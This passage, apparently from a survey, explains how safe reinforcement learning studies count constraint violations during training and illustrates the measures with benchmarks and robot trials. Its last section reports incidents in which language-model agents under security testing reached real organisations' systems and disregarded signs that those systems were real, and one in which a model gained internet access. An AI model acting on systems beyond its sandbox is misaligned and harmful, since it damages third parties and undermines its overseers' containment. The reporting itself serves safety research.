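Here $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ training steps, and training runs from step $T_0$ to step $T_1$. With equal blocks, the cumulative violation is the average overrun divided by the limit. The robot's overruns are 30, 22, 14, 6 and 2, then five zeros. They average 7.4, so it is 0.74.

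A second robot has a cost of 16.4 throughout. A third repeats the first robot's run and then continues for ninety more blocks at a cost of 8.

| Measure | Falling cost | Constant cost | Falling cost, then 90 more blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-policy cost (limit 10) | 8 | 16.4 | 8 |
| Cost rate | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Cumulative violation | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.074 |
| Total violations | 16,400 | 16,400 | 88,400 |
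| Total overrun | 7,400 | 6,400 | 7,400 |

The first two robots have the same cost rate, although only the first learned to be safe. The second scores better on cumulative violation despite never meeting its limit. The first robot committed more of its violations early, and its safe episodes kept its total equal to the second robot's, but those episodes do not reduce its cumulative violation.

The third robot has the same dangerous start as the first, but its cost rate is about half as high and its cumulative violation a tenth as high. Its mean cost over the whole run is 8.84, below the limit. Cost rate and cumulative violation are both divided by the length of training, so a researcher can lower them by continuing to train a policy that is already safe. Longer training does not reduce the total overrun, which is the strong regret of the earlier section.

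Two recent theoretical papers differ on the same point, though both call their total a violation. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) adds up the differences between cost and limit, then replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. By that definition, the first robot's total is 6,400 after ten blocks, and 32 more blocks at a cost of 8 would bring it to zero. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) sets a limit for each step and adds up only the amounts over the limit, so a safe step cannot offset an unsafe one even within an episode.

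### All cost or only the excess?

Ray and colleagues argue for counting all cost, though they concede that this choice is "potentially controversial". They say that equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk. If a robot runs 1,000 episodes at a cost of 9.9 each, and that cost is within the limit, it commits 9,900 violations but has a cumulative violation of zero, the same as a robot that commits none. As a simple check, the cost rate multiplied by the average episode length should not exceed the limit.

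One reason to count only the excess is that, according to the same paper, safety requirements have a saturation point. If 10 violations per episode are acceptable, a robot with 8 meets the requirement, and adding its violations to the total makes it harder to compare with robots that exceeded the limit. Counting all violations also lets episodes below the limit offset those above it. The third robot passes Ray and colleagues' check because 8.84 is below 10, even though each of its first five blocks was over the limit.

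Whether to count all violations or only those above the limit depends on what the limit represents. If a motor can tolerate ten brief overloads per episode without wearing out, only the overloads beyond ten matter. If each violation puts a pedestrian at risk, and the designer chose 10 because nothing lower seemed achievable, all 9,900 violations matter. With a hard limit, $d$ is zero, so all cost is excess and the two counts are equal. However, cumulative violation is then undefined, because its formula divides by $d$.

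A study can report both totals, since they come from the same log. Ray and colleagues use the excess to judge final policies and all cost to judge training.

A robot can exceed its limit less often with one controller than with another, but by a larger amount. In the ADRC experiments, Zhang and colleagues report both the frequency and the average size of violations. On CarPush, PPO with their multiplier was over the limit 42% of the time and DDPG 47%, but the average violation was 11.7 for PPO and 2.9 for DDPG.

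### Long unsafe stretches

None of these measures distinguishes twenty brief violations from one long one. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that does, the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. They argue that a long stretch of violations does more harm than a few scattered ones and teaches the robot less. A robot learns where the edge of a forbidden area is by touching it repeatedly, and learns little about the edge while deep inside.

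The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of training. Eckel and colleagues use the first, middle and last third.
2. For each episode in that part, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
3. For each batch of episodes collected between updates, keep only the highest of these values.
4. Keep the worst share α of the batches. Their experiments use the worst 10%.
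5. Average the values that remain.

If $m_\tau$ is the longest unsafe run in episode $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length, a batch $D$ has the value $\max_{\tau \in D} (m_\tau / l_\tau)$. For the delivery robot, 20 consecutive violations give an episode a value of 20/400, or 0.05, while 20 isolated violations give 1/400, or 0.0025.

Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms with three random seeds each. One task was Point Circle, in which a simple robot earns reward for driving in a circle but must stay within a boundary. The cost limit was 25. The table shows four of the algorithms. SAC-Lagrangian is Soft Actor-Critic with a multiplier, and WCSAC is a version of it that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes instead of the average over all episodes.

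| Method | Episodes per batch | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 74.7 |
| CPO | 20 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 13.2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 182.4 |
| WCSAC | 1 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 92.7 |

SAC-Lagrangian had about twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.17), but its unsafe runs were shorter early in training (0.71 against 0.83) and much shorter later. Eckel and colleagues conclude that the cost rate and the learning curves did not show how dangerous TRPO-Lagrangian's exploration was.

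The third step makes this comparison unfair. TRPO-Lagrangian's value for each batch is the worst of twenty episodes, while SAC-Lagrangian's comes from a single episode. Suppose two robots behave identically, with an unsafe run lasting 80% of one episode in twenty and 10% of each of the others. With one episode per batch, half of the worst tenth of batches score 0.8 and half score 0.1, so the EMCC is 0.45. With twenty episodes per batch, about 64% of batches contain at least one bad episode, so the whole worst tenth scores 0.8 and the EMCC is 0.8. The difference in batch size could easily account for the early gap between 0.83 and 0.71, even before allowing for the noise from using only three seeds.

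SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC are a better comparison, since both collect one episode at a time. WCSAC's cost rate was little more than half of SAC-Lagrangian's, but its unsafe runs were longer in every third of training, so the two measures can disagree. On Circle2D, a small task that Eckel and colleagues designed, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11 at the hardest level, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. CPO's batches held ten episodes, which should have raised its EMCC, so batch size is unlikely to explain the difference.

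A controller can have short unsafe runs without being cautious. SAC-Lagrangian was the best at driving in circles, with a return of 57.5, while WCSAC's was 1.3. A robot that circles quickly probably crosses the boundary and comes back on every lap, so its violations are short even if there are many of them. Circle2D is a clearer case, because the robot earns more the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden zone. On the upper three levels, TRPO-Lagrangian drove straight through the zone in about 9 steps out of 50. It had the lowest EMCC late in training, around 0.2, yet its final cost was 9 against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues point out that the cost curve shows this, so their measure needs to be read alongside cost.

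Dividing by episode length helps if episodes can end early. In a task with a one-legged hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode early in training than another variant of Soft Actor-Critic, but largely because its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76. However, three unsafe steps in a four-step episode score the same as 750 in a thousand-step episode. Also reporting the longest unsafe run in steps would distinguish these cases.

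### The worst episodes

A *worst-case tail average* describes bad episodes instead of typical ones. The standard version is *conditional value at risk*:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\,C \mid C \ge q_\alpha\,\right],$$

where $C$ is an episode's cost and $q_\alpha$ is the level that only a share α of episodes reach. For the delivery robot that tosses a coin between its two routes, the mean cost is 10, but the average over the worst half of episodes is 20.

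On a navigation task called Point Goal, Eckel and colleagues found that CPO's final policies had a mean cost of 42.6 and an average cost of 85.2 over the worst half of test episodes. The second figure is exactly twice the first, so the better half of the episodes had no cost. The mean alone doesn't show this split and would suggest that the robot was somewhat unsafe in every episode.

Many episodes can also exceed the limit even when the average cost is below it. For a simulated swimmer, Zhang and colleagues report final policies with average costs between 17 and 22 that broke the limit in 12% to 38% of cases. The policy with the highest average, 22.4, broke it less often (28%) than one with an average of 21.3 (38%).

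Tail averages need many episodes. Eckel and colleagues tested each of these final policies on ten episodes, so the worst tenth would be a single episode. Tail averages also don't show how violations cluster within an episode, or when the bad episodes happened unless they are calculated separately for each part of training.

### A separate count for each rule

If a robot has several safety rules, its total number of violations can stay the same while it breaks one rule less often and another more often. Suppose the delivery robot must also obey a speed limit. Early in training, it commits 30 violations per episode in pedestrian areas and 10 for speeding. Later, it commits 2 in pedestrian areas and 38 for speeding. The total is 40 both times, although the robot now behaves quite differently.

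Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, accept a single total as a summary but propose keeping a list of counts as well:

$$J^{\text{safety}}(\pi) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{T} c_1(s_i,a_i),\;\ldots,\;\sum_{i=1}^{T} c_K(s_i,a_i)\right),$$

where $c_j$ is the cost for rule $j$, $T$ is the number of steps and $K$ is the number of rules. They recommend plotting these counts throughout training and after the controller goes into use.

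Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each safety rule, but to compare algorithms, Ray and colleagues combined these into a single cost of 1 for any step on which the robot broke at least one rule. A step on which the robot both enters a hazard and hits a vase therefore adds only 1. This keeps the comparison simple, but the total doesn't show which rules were hard to learn. Even with a separate count for each rule, a graze and a serious collision that break the same rule count equally unless the cost reflects severity.

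### What CRAX adds to final scores

CRAX, published in June 2026, is the largest of these comparisons. Its eight tasks include reaching goals among hazards, pushing a block, walking under a low ceiling, keeping to a speed limit and walking with some legs off the ground. Each task has three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and seven safe methods on all 24 versions, for 500 million steps with ten seeds, and tested each final policy over 128 episodes against a limit of 25.

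| Method | How it handles cost | Ended below the limit (of 24) | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | PID multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an input | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that rises while cost is above the limit | 17 | 8 |
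| FOCOPS | Trust region | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliably safe method but seldom earned the most reward. P3O and FOCOPS more often earned the most reward but broke the limit on more tasks. The ranking by reward is provisional because changing one general PPO setting, the cap on how far an update can move the policy, raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O on block pushing from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Their costs hardly changed.

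The pass mark also exaggerates small differences. CRPO failed on ten versions, but on seven of them its cost was between 25.0 and 26.3. One of PPO-Sauté's failures had a cost of 480, and it counts the same in the table.

Tomilin and colleagues report two measures of training for four methods on the easiest level: cumulative violation and *reward efficiency*. Reward efficiency is the average return over the whole of training divided by the best final return that any of the constrained methods reached on the task. A method scores close to 1 if it learns early and lower if it catches up only at the end.

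P3O learned fastest, with an average efficiency of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any method exceeded the limit, except one in which a robot drives in circles. PPO-PID had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit, as its designers intended.

The largest gap between training and final results came from the humanoid with a speed limit. All four methods ended safely, with costs between 3.1 and 19.3, but three of them had exceeded the cost limit during training. A table of final results lists P3O as safe, with a cost of 19.3, but its average overrun during training was larger than the cost limit itself. If every episode ran for its full 2,000 steps, the 500 million training steps made up 250,000 episodes, and P3O's total overrun was more than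 six million units of cost.

Only FOCOPS never exceeded the limit on this task, but it hardly learned to walk, with a final reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. Cost alone cannot distinguish careful learning from doing nothing. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) addresses this by counting the training episodes in which the robot reaches its goal and, separately, those in which it does so without any violation. A robot that stands still scores zero on both. However, these counts don't distinguish an episode with one violation from an episode with 300, since the safe count excludes both.

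These training results cover half the methods and a third of the versions. There may be far more early violations at the hardest level, which has more hazards and stricter rules, but the paper gives no cumulative totals for them.

### Which episodes count

Ray and colleagues advise measuring everything the learner does, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give a practical reason to do so. Real systems usually have no separate environment for testing, so a robot that learns on the street also makes its exploratory mistakes there.

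Many studies measure something other than violations during training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs separate evaluation episodes alongside each training episode and averages their cost. This is a sensible way to check its theorem, which concerns each policy's expected cost, but it leaves out the cost incurred in the training episodes. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) reports the share of held-out test episodes that contain any violation. Its training curve combines the task cost and the safety penalty into a single reward, so it does not show violations separately.

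CRAX is ambiguous about whether cumulative violation is measured in training or in evaluation. Tomilin and colleagues define it using a policy's "evaluated" cost, but in describing their experimental settings they say that reported costs are sums from training episodes, logged every million steps. The second description is more specific, so the training measures, unlike the final scores, probably reflect costs the learner incurred in training. The logging interval also matters, because the delivery robot's 400,000-step run would end before the first entry.

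Some measures deliberately leave out the start of training. Belouadah and colleagues define *violation frequency* as the share of training cycles, after the first 30% of training, in which the average cost is above the limit. This suits their aim of comparing how much methods oscillate and how quickly they recover. For the delivery robot, the measure omits the first three blocks and gives 2 out of 7 blocks, or 29%, instead of 5 out of 10. The omitted blocks contain 9,600 of the 16,400 violations and 89% of the total overrun.

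Their second measure, *time to safety*, is the number of cycles a method takes to get back under the limit after exceeding it. The delivery robot's first overrun has a time to safety of five blocks. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the overrun, so the figure would be the same if the cost had started at 11 instead of 40.

### Seeds and limits that never bind

Tomilin and colleagues also used their 20-seed runs, all on the easiest level, to find out how many seeds are needed for a reliable comparison. They measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval around the average final score, as a percentage of that average. It was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and each extra seed after that reduced it by less. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and about 30% on the hardest.

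If a method's average final cost is 20 and the half-width is 40%, the interval runs from 12 to 28, so three seeds are too few to tell whether the method meets a limit of 25. With a half-width of 22%, the interval runs from 15.6 to 24.4, which is entirely below the limit. Both Safety Gym and the EMCC study used three seeds. These percentages are for final scores, averaged over reward and cost, so measures of early training may need more or fewer seeds.

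More seeds do not help if the limit is so loose that no method exceeds it. Ordinary PPO, which does not try to avoid cost, ended with costs of 20.2 and 15.0 on two of CRAX's eight easiest tasks, the humanoid under a ceiling and a walker on a path with hazards. None of the four methods measured during training ever exceeded the limit on either task, so each has a cumulative violation of zero on both. Averaging these zeros with the other results makes every method look safer and shrinks the differences between them.

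Running an unconstrained learner shows whether a limit binds, but only for that learner. Soft Actor-Critic, also unconstrained, exceeded the limit on the same humanoid task. A fair check therefore uses the algorithm that the safe method is built on.

### How little zero violations prove

Suppose a policy completes $n$ independent test episodes without a violation. If its true chance of a violation in an episode is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

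$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

This $p$ is a 95% upper bound. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Test episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the chance per episode |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Even if none of CRAX's 128 test episodes contains a violation, that result is compatible with a violation rate of one episode in 43. A designer would need about three million episodes without a violation to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million.

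The bound also assumes that the policy stays the same. A thousand clean episodes spread over a training run limit the average chance of a violation across all the policies in that run, but one of those policies could be much worse than the average. Likewise, ten seeds with 128 clean episodes each give a bound of 0.23% for the method's average policy, but the bound for any one of the ten policies is still 2.3%. These bounds cover only conditions like those in the test, so icy streets would have to be tested separately.

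### A minimal report

A study can avoid most of these problems by reporting a few more numbers, nearly all of them from logs it already has.

1. Total violations and total overrun from the first training step, with exploration noise on, and the number of steps and episodes. Ninety extra safe blocks cut the delivery robot's cumulative violation from 0.74 to 0.074 but left its total overrun at 7,400.
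2. The same totals for each third of training, or a finer division if most learning happens early. A falling cost and a constant one can have the same cost rate of 0.041.
3. A separate count for each safety rule, because a constant total can hide a robot that has swapped one kind of violation for another.
4. The longest unsafe run in steps, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, and the number of episodes per batch. CPO and WCSAC had equal cost rates on Circle2D but very different unsafe runs, and batch size alone can move EMCC from 0.45 to 0.80.
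5. Return and average episode length next to every cost. FOCOPS stayed within the humanoid's speed limit by barely walking, and the hopper's cost per episode was low partly because it kept falling over.
6. The final policy's actual cost, not just whether it passed, with at least five seeds and a confidence interval. CRAX's pass mark puts a cost of 25.2 in the same category as one of 480.
7. The number of test episodes behind any claim of zero violations, with the upper bound of about $3/n$.
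8. The cost of the same learner trained without constraints, since two of CRAX's easiest tasks had limits that PPO met by accident.

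## Simulated violations and real harm during training

In the example above, the delivery robot committed 16,400 violations while it learned. These violations harmed nobody if the robot trained in a simulator, but on real streets each one would have put pedestrians at risk. None of the measures distinguishes these two cases.

A violation matters in itself if it harms something outside the training program, such as a person or the robot's own joints. Other violations matter only as evidence, for example of what the same learning method might do on a street.

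### Why early violations might not matter

Researchers who train entirely in simulation have a good reason to evaluate only the final policy. A simulated robot can crash any number of times without damage, and if nothing in the simulation can affect the outside world, early violations waste only computing time. If the simulator is accurate, the finished policy will behave in the real world as it did in simulation. If learning stops before the robot is deployed, it never explores among real people.

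Designers can even start with loose limits and tighten them as the policy improves, so that the robot can learn the basic movement first. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) and *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) describe this approach for bicycle robots that jump and do flips. A single landing at too high a speed can fracture the real robot's hardware, but the extra early violations in simulation break nothing, as with the ANYmal robot's phased-in penalties.

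The reasoning is sound if all its assumptions hold. Each of them can fail.

### How accurate the simulator is

A policy learns to stay within limits in its training simulator, so a small error in that simulator can use up a narrow safety margin. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) measured this effect with a four-rotor drone. The researchers trained a policy in one simulator and ran it unchanged on 100 trajectories in another with more realistic physics. The drone's deepest incursion into an obstacle's space rose from an average of 0.1 millimetres to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The researchers suggest making obstacles larger during training to cover the difference.

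They also flew a physical drone on a tenth of the test cases, ten flights in all, with no incursions. This is encouraging, but by the bound in the previous section, the true rate could still be as high as about one incursion in four flights.

*SPiDR* (2025) builds the margin into training. It varies the simulator's physical properties and adds to the cost wherever the variants give different predictions of what will happen next. For instance, if they gave different predictions of how far the delivery robot slides when it brakes, late braking would have a higher cost. Policies trained this way met their safety constraints on two real robots without further learning, and the other methods tested did worse on safety.

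Other evidence for accurate simulation is harder to check. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, adapted Recovery RL, a method that hands control to a second policy when it predicts danger. The original method trains its danger predictor on demonstrations before the robot explores. Zhou and colleagues dropped that stage and so lost its protection during exploration. In simulations based on real driving data, their version reduced the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL alone. They then deployed it on a fleet of real vehicles and reported performance "mirroring the results in simulation". The paper gives no collision counts or distances for the fleet, so readers cannot check that claim.

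Some systems have no adequate simulator. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe data centre cooling plants as too complex to model properly, so a controller for one has to learn from data from the real plant. Some real systems also allow only one action per hour, and at that pace Point's ten million training steps would take more than 1,100 years. Designers can instead start from the records of an existing controller, but these rarely contain violations, so they reveal little about where the danger begins.

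### Learning that continues on the real machine

A designer may also want a robot to keep learning after it leaves the simulator, to correct for the simulator's errors, but its exploration then has real consequences.

*SLAC* (2025) uses simulation to make this second phase gentler. The simulated robot first learns a repertoire of movements without a particular task, losing reward for large or jerky commands, collisions and excessive force. The real robot then learns its task by choosing from this repertoire, so even a random choice should be milder than a random motor command. However, the safety term is a fixed penalty, which discourages collisions but does not rule them out.

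In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) counted collisions while an industrial arm learned to fit parts together. Because this task requires contact, they defined a collision as a contact force above a set maximum. Before each movement, a program checked that the arm could reach the commanded position without exceeding a speed limit, and kept the arm still if it could not. The program also ended the episode, but only after a collision had happened.

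The first test of a penalty for safety violations was in simulation, where a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole with one millimetre of clearance. Eight versions of the controller each trained for six sessions of 50,000 steps, three with the penalty and three without. Sessions averaged 267 collisions with the penalty and 386 without it, a reduction of 31%. Across the eight versions, the reduction ranged from 1% (from 457 collisions to 451) to 53%. (The paper prints percentages as high as 115 because it divides by the smaller count.) Even with the penalty, the simulated arm collided about once every nine seconds.

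They then trained the two best versions on the real arm, always with the penalty. One version used *parallel control*, which combines position and force commands. The other used *admittance control*, which makes the arm yield to contact somewhat like a spring. The table gives the average number of collisions per session.

| Task | Penalty | Steps per session | Parallel control | Admittance control |
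|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated peg | No | 50,000 | 206 | 462 |
| Simulated peg | Yes | 50,000 | 121 | 300 |
| Real ring onto a bolt | Yes | 20,000 | 45 | 34 |
| Real peg into a pulley | Yes | 20,000 | 26 | 4 |

A real session has about 17 minutes of movement, so with parallel control the arm collided about every 22 seconds while learning the ring task. The penalty probably helped on the real arm too, but every session there used it, so its effect there can't be isolated.

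Parallel control had far fewer collisions than the other version in simulation but more on both real tasks. Each version had two real sessions, and the parts to fit together were different, so this reversal could be due to chance or to a difference between the tasks. Still, a designer who used the simulated counts to choose the safer version for the real arm would have chosen the one that collided more there.

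### SOOPER: exploring with a safe policy in reserve

The real arm began with nearly random commands. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start instead from a policy that is safe but not very good at the task. Their method, SOOPER, needs a safe baseline and combines pessimism about cost with optimism about reward, as DOPE does. Unlike DOPE, it works with neural networks and continuous movement, and has no opening phase in which the robot runs only the baseline.

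The baseline, called a *prior policy*, can come from a simulator or from recorded data. It has to keep expected cost within the limit $d$ in every version of the environment that is plausible at the start, so it tends to be cautious. As the robot gathers experience, SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict what each action will lead to, and uses their disagreement to measure how uncertain each prediction is.

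At each step, SOOPER estimates the cost of taking the proposed action once and following the prior from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \bigl(c_k + \kappa\, u_k\bigr)\right].$$

Here $c_k$ is the predicted cost $k$ steps later, $u_k$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and $\kappa$ sets the degree of pessimism. The robot carries out the proposed action at step $t$ only if

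$$\text{cost so far} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

where the cost so far is discounted in the same way. Otherwise the prior chooses the action.

Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 10 violations per episode and has already committed 3. Its policy proposes an unfamiliar street. Ignoring discounting, the networks predict 2 more violations if the robot enters the street and then follows the prior, and uncertainty adds 4. The total is 9, which is under the limit, so the robot may enter. If uncertainty added 8, the total would be 13, which is over the limit, and the prior would take over.

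This works because each check includes the cost of returning to the prior right after the action, so an approved action leaves enough of the limit for the prior to finish the episode. The rule also counts violations the robot has actually committed, so it becomes stricter during an unlucky episode, whereas a Lagrange multiplier changes only between updates.

The policy trains on imagined episodes that the networks generate, where mistakes are harmless. An imagined episode ends when the prior would have taken over, and the policy receives a deliberately low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from then on. Training therefore favors avoiding the takeover when the policy can safely earn more by itself. The policy also receives a bonus for unfamiliar actions, because data about them reduces the uncertainty and widens the range of actions the real robot is allowed to take.

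When Wendl and colleagues trained without ending imagined episodes where the prior stepped in, costs remained high on two tasks because the learner got no signal of the intervention. With these endings, the prior stepped in less and less often. This addresses the problem of a policy that depends on its safety filter, since the learner learns which of its proposals would have caused a takeover.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof requires a safe prior and uncertainty estimates wide enough to include the truth. The practical version of the method cannot guarantee the second condition, because networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

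This version was tested on five simulated tasks. The prior was trained under one set of physical properties, and SOOPER then learned under another. Each method was judged by its highest average cost at any point in training, a much stricter test than the cost of the final policy. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks. It also stayed safe when random noise shifted each command by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, a type of disturbance the proof does not cover.

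### The race-car trial

In the hardware trial, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It received 60 commands per second, and both its steering and its position measurements were delayed. SOOPER started with a prior from a simulator and learned on the real car in five separate runs. By the end, the car earned about twice as much reward as the prior, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. Wendl and colleagues repeated the trial with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the cost again stayed within the limit.

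This is stronger evidence than a simulated benchmark, because the limit held while a real machine was learning. The car could still have hit a tyre without exceeding the limit, because the cost of a contact is the car's kinetic energy. A touch at half the speed adds a quarter as much cost, and a gentle one adds very little. That is a sensible way to measure damage to a model car, but a designer who wanted no contact at all would need a different constraint. On the real car, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER only with its prior, not with other learning methods, so the trial does not show how much cost a simpler method would have incurred.

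The trial fits the argument for simulation, because the prior's violations in the simulator were harmless and helped produce a policy that made the first real episodes safe. But that safety depended on the prior being cautious enough to allow for the simulator's errors.

### Backups that fail and falls that do less damage

A backup controller that is too weak can be worse than none. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a recovery controller to catch a legged robot whenever it leaves a safe region that the designer defines. When the recovery controller was too weak, the robot fell about three times as often during training as with ordinary PPO and earned almost no reward. All these falls were in simulation, and the researchers leave hardware tests for later work. They also say that their method does not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

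*SafeFall* (2025) aims to reduce the damage a humanoid robot suffers in each fall. One network detects when a fall has become unavoidable, and a separate policy then controls the robot to soften the landing. Compared with unprotected falls, this reduced the peak contact force by 68.3% and the force between the robot's joints by 66.8%. Counting each fall as one violation would not capture this improvement, even though softer landings could determine whether a robot survives training on real ground.

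### Whether the simulation is sealed off

An ordinary physics simulator is sealed off almost automatically. The simulated delivery robot's policy produces numbers, and only the simulator receives them.

Language-model agents are different because they act by writing commands for ordinary software, so they can affect any computer they can reach. They also begin a task with broad abilities from earlier training, so their violations need not come from a lack of skill early on. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes four incidents in which models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented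 the incidents, though it also faults the models for disregarding evidence that the systems were real. It has since added tests for this behaviour, increased monitoring, hardened its training and test environments, and set stricter requirements for outside partners. OpenAI had a related problem in training, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

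These reports document real consequences, which a simulated benchmark cannot do, but they are weak evidence about how often such incidents occur. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. The company's search of about 141,000 transcripts found the first three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. Without a control group, the incidents also cannot show which change would have made the most difference. Anthropic later recreated part of the situation in a simulation, where the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The simulation allows the models to be compared, but only by removing the real targets, and Anthropic is cautious about how well the result carries over. The companies also choose which incidents and details to publish. Anthropic has agreed to an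 independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, with access to transcripts and staff, which should make its account easier to check.
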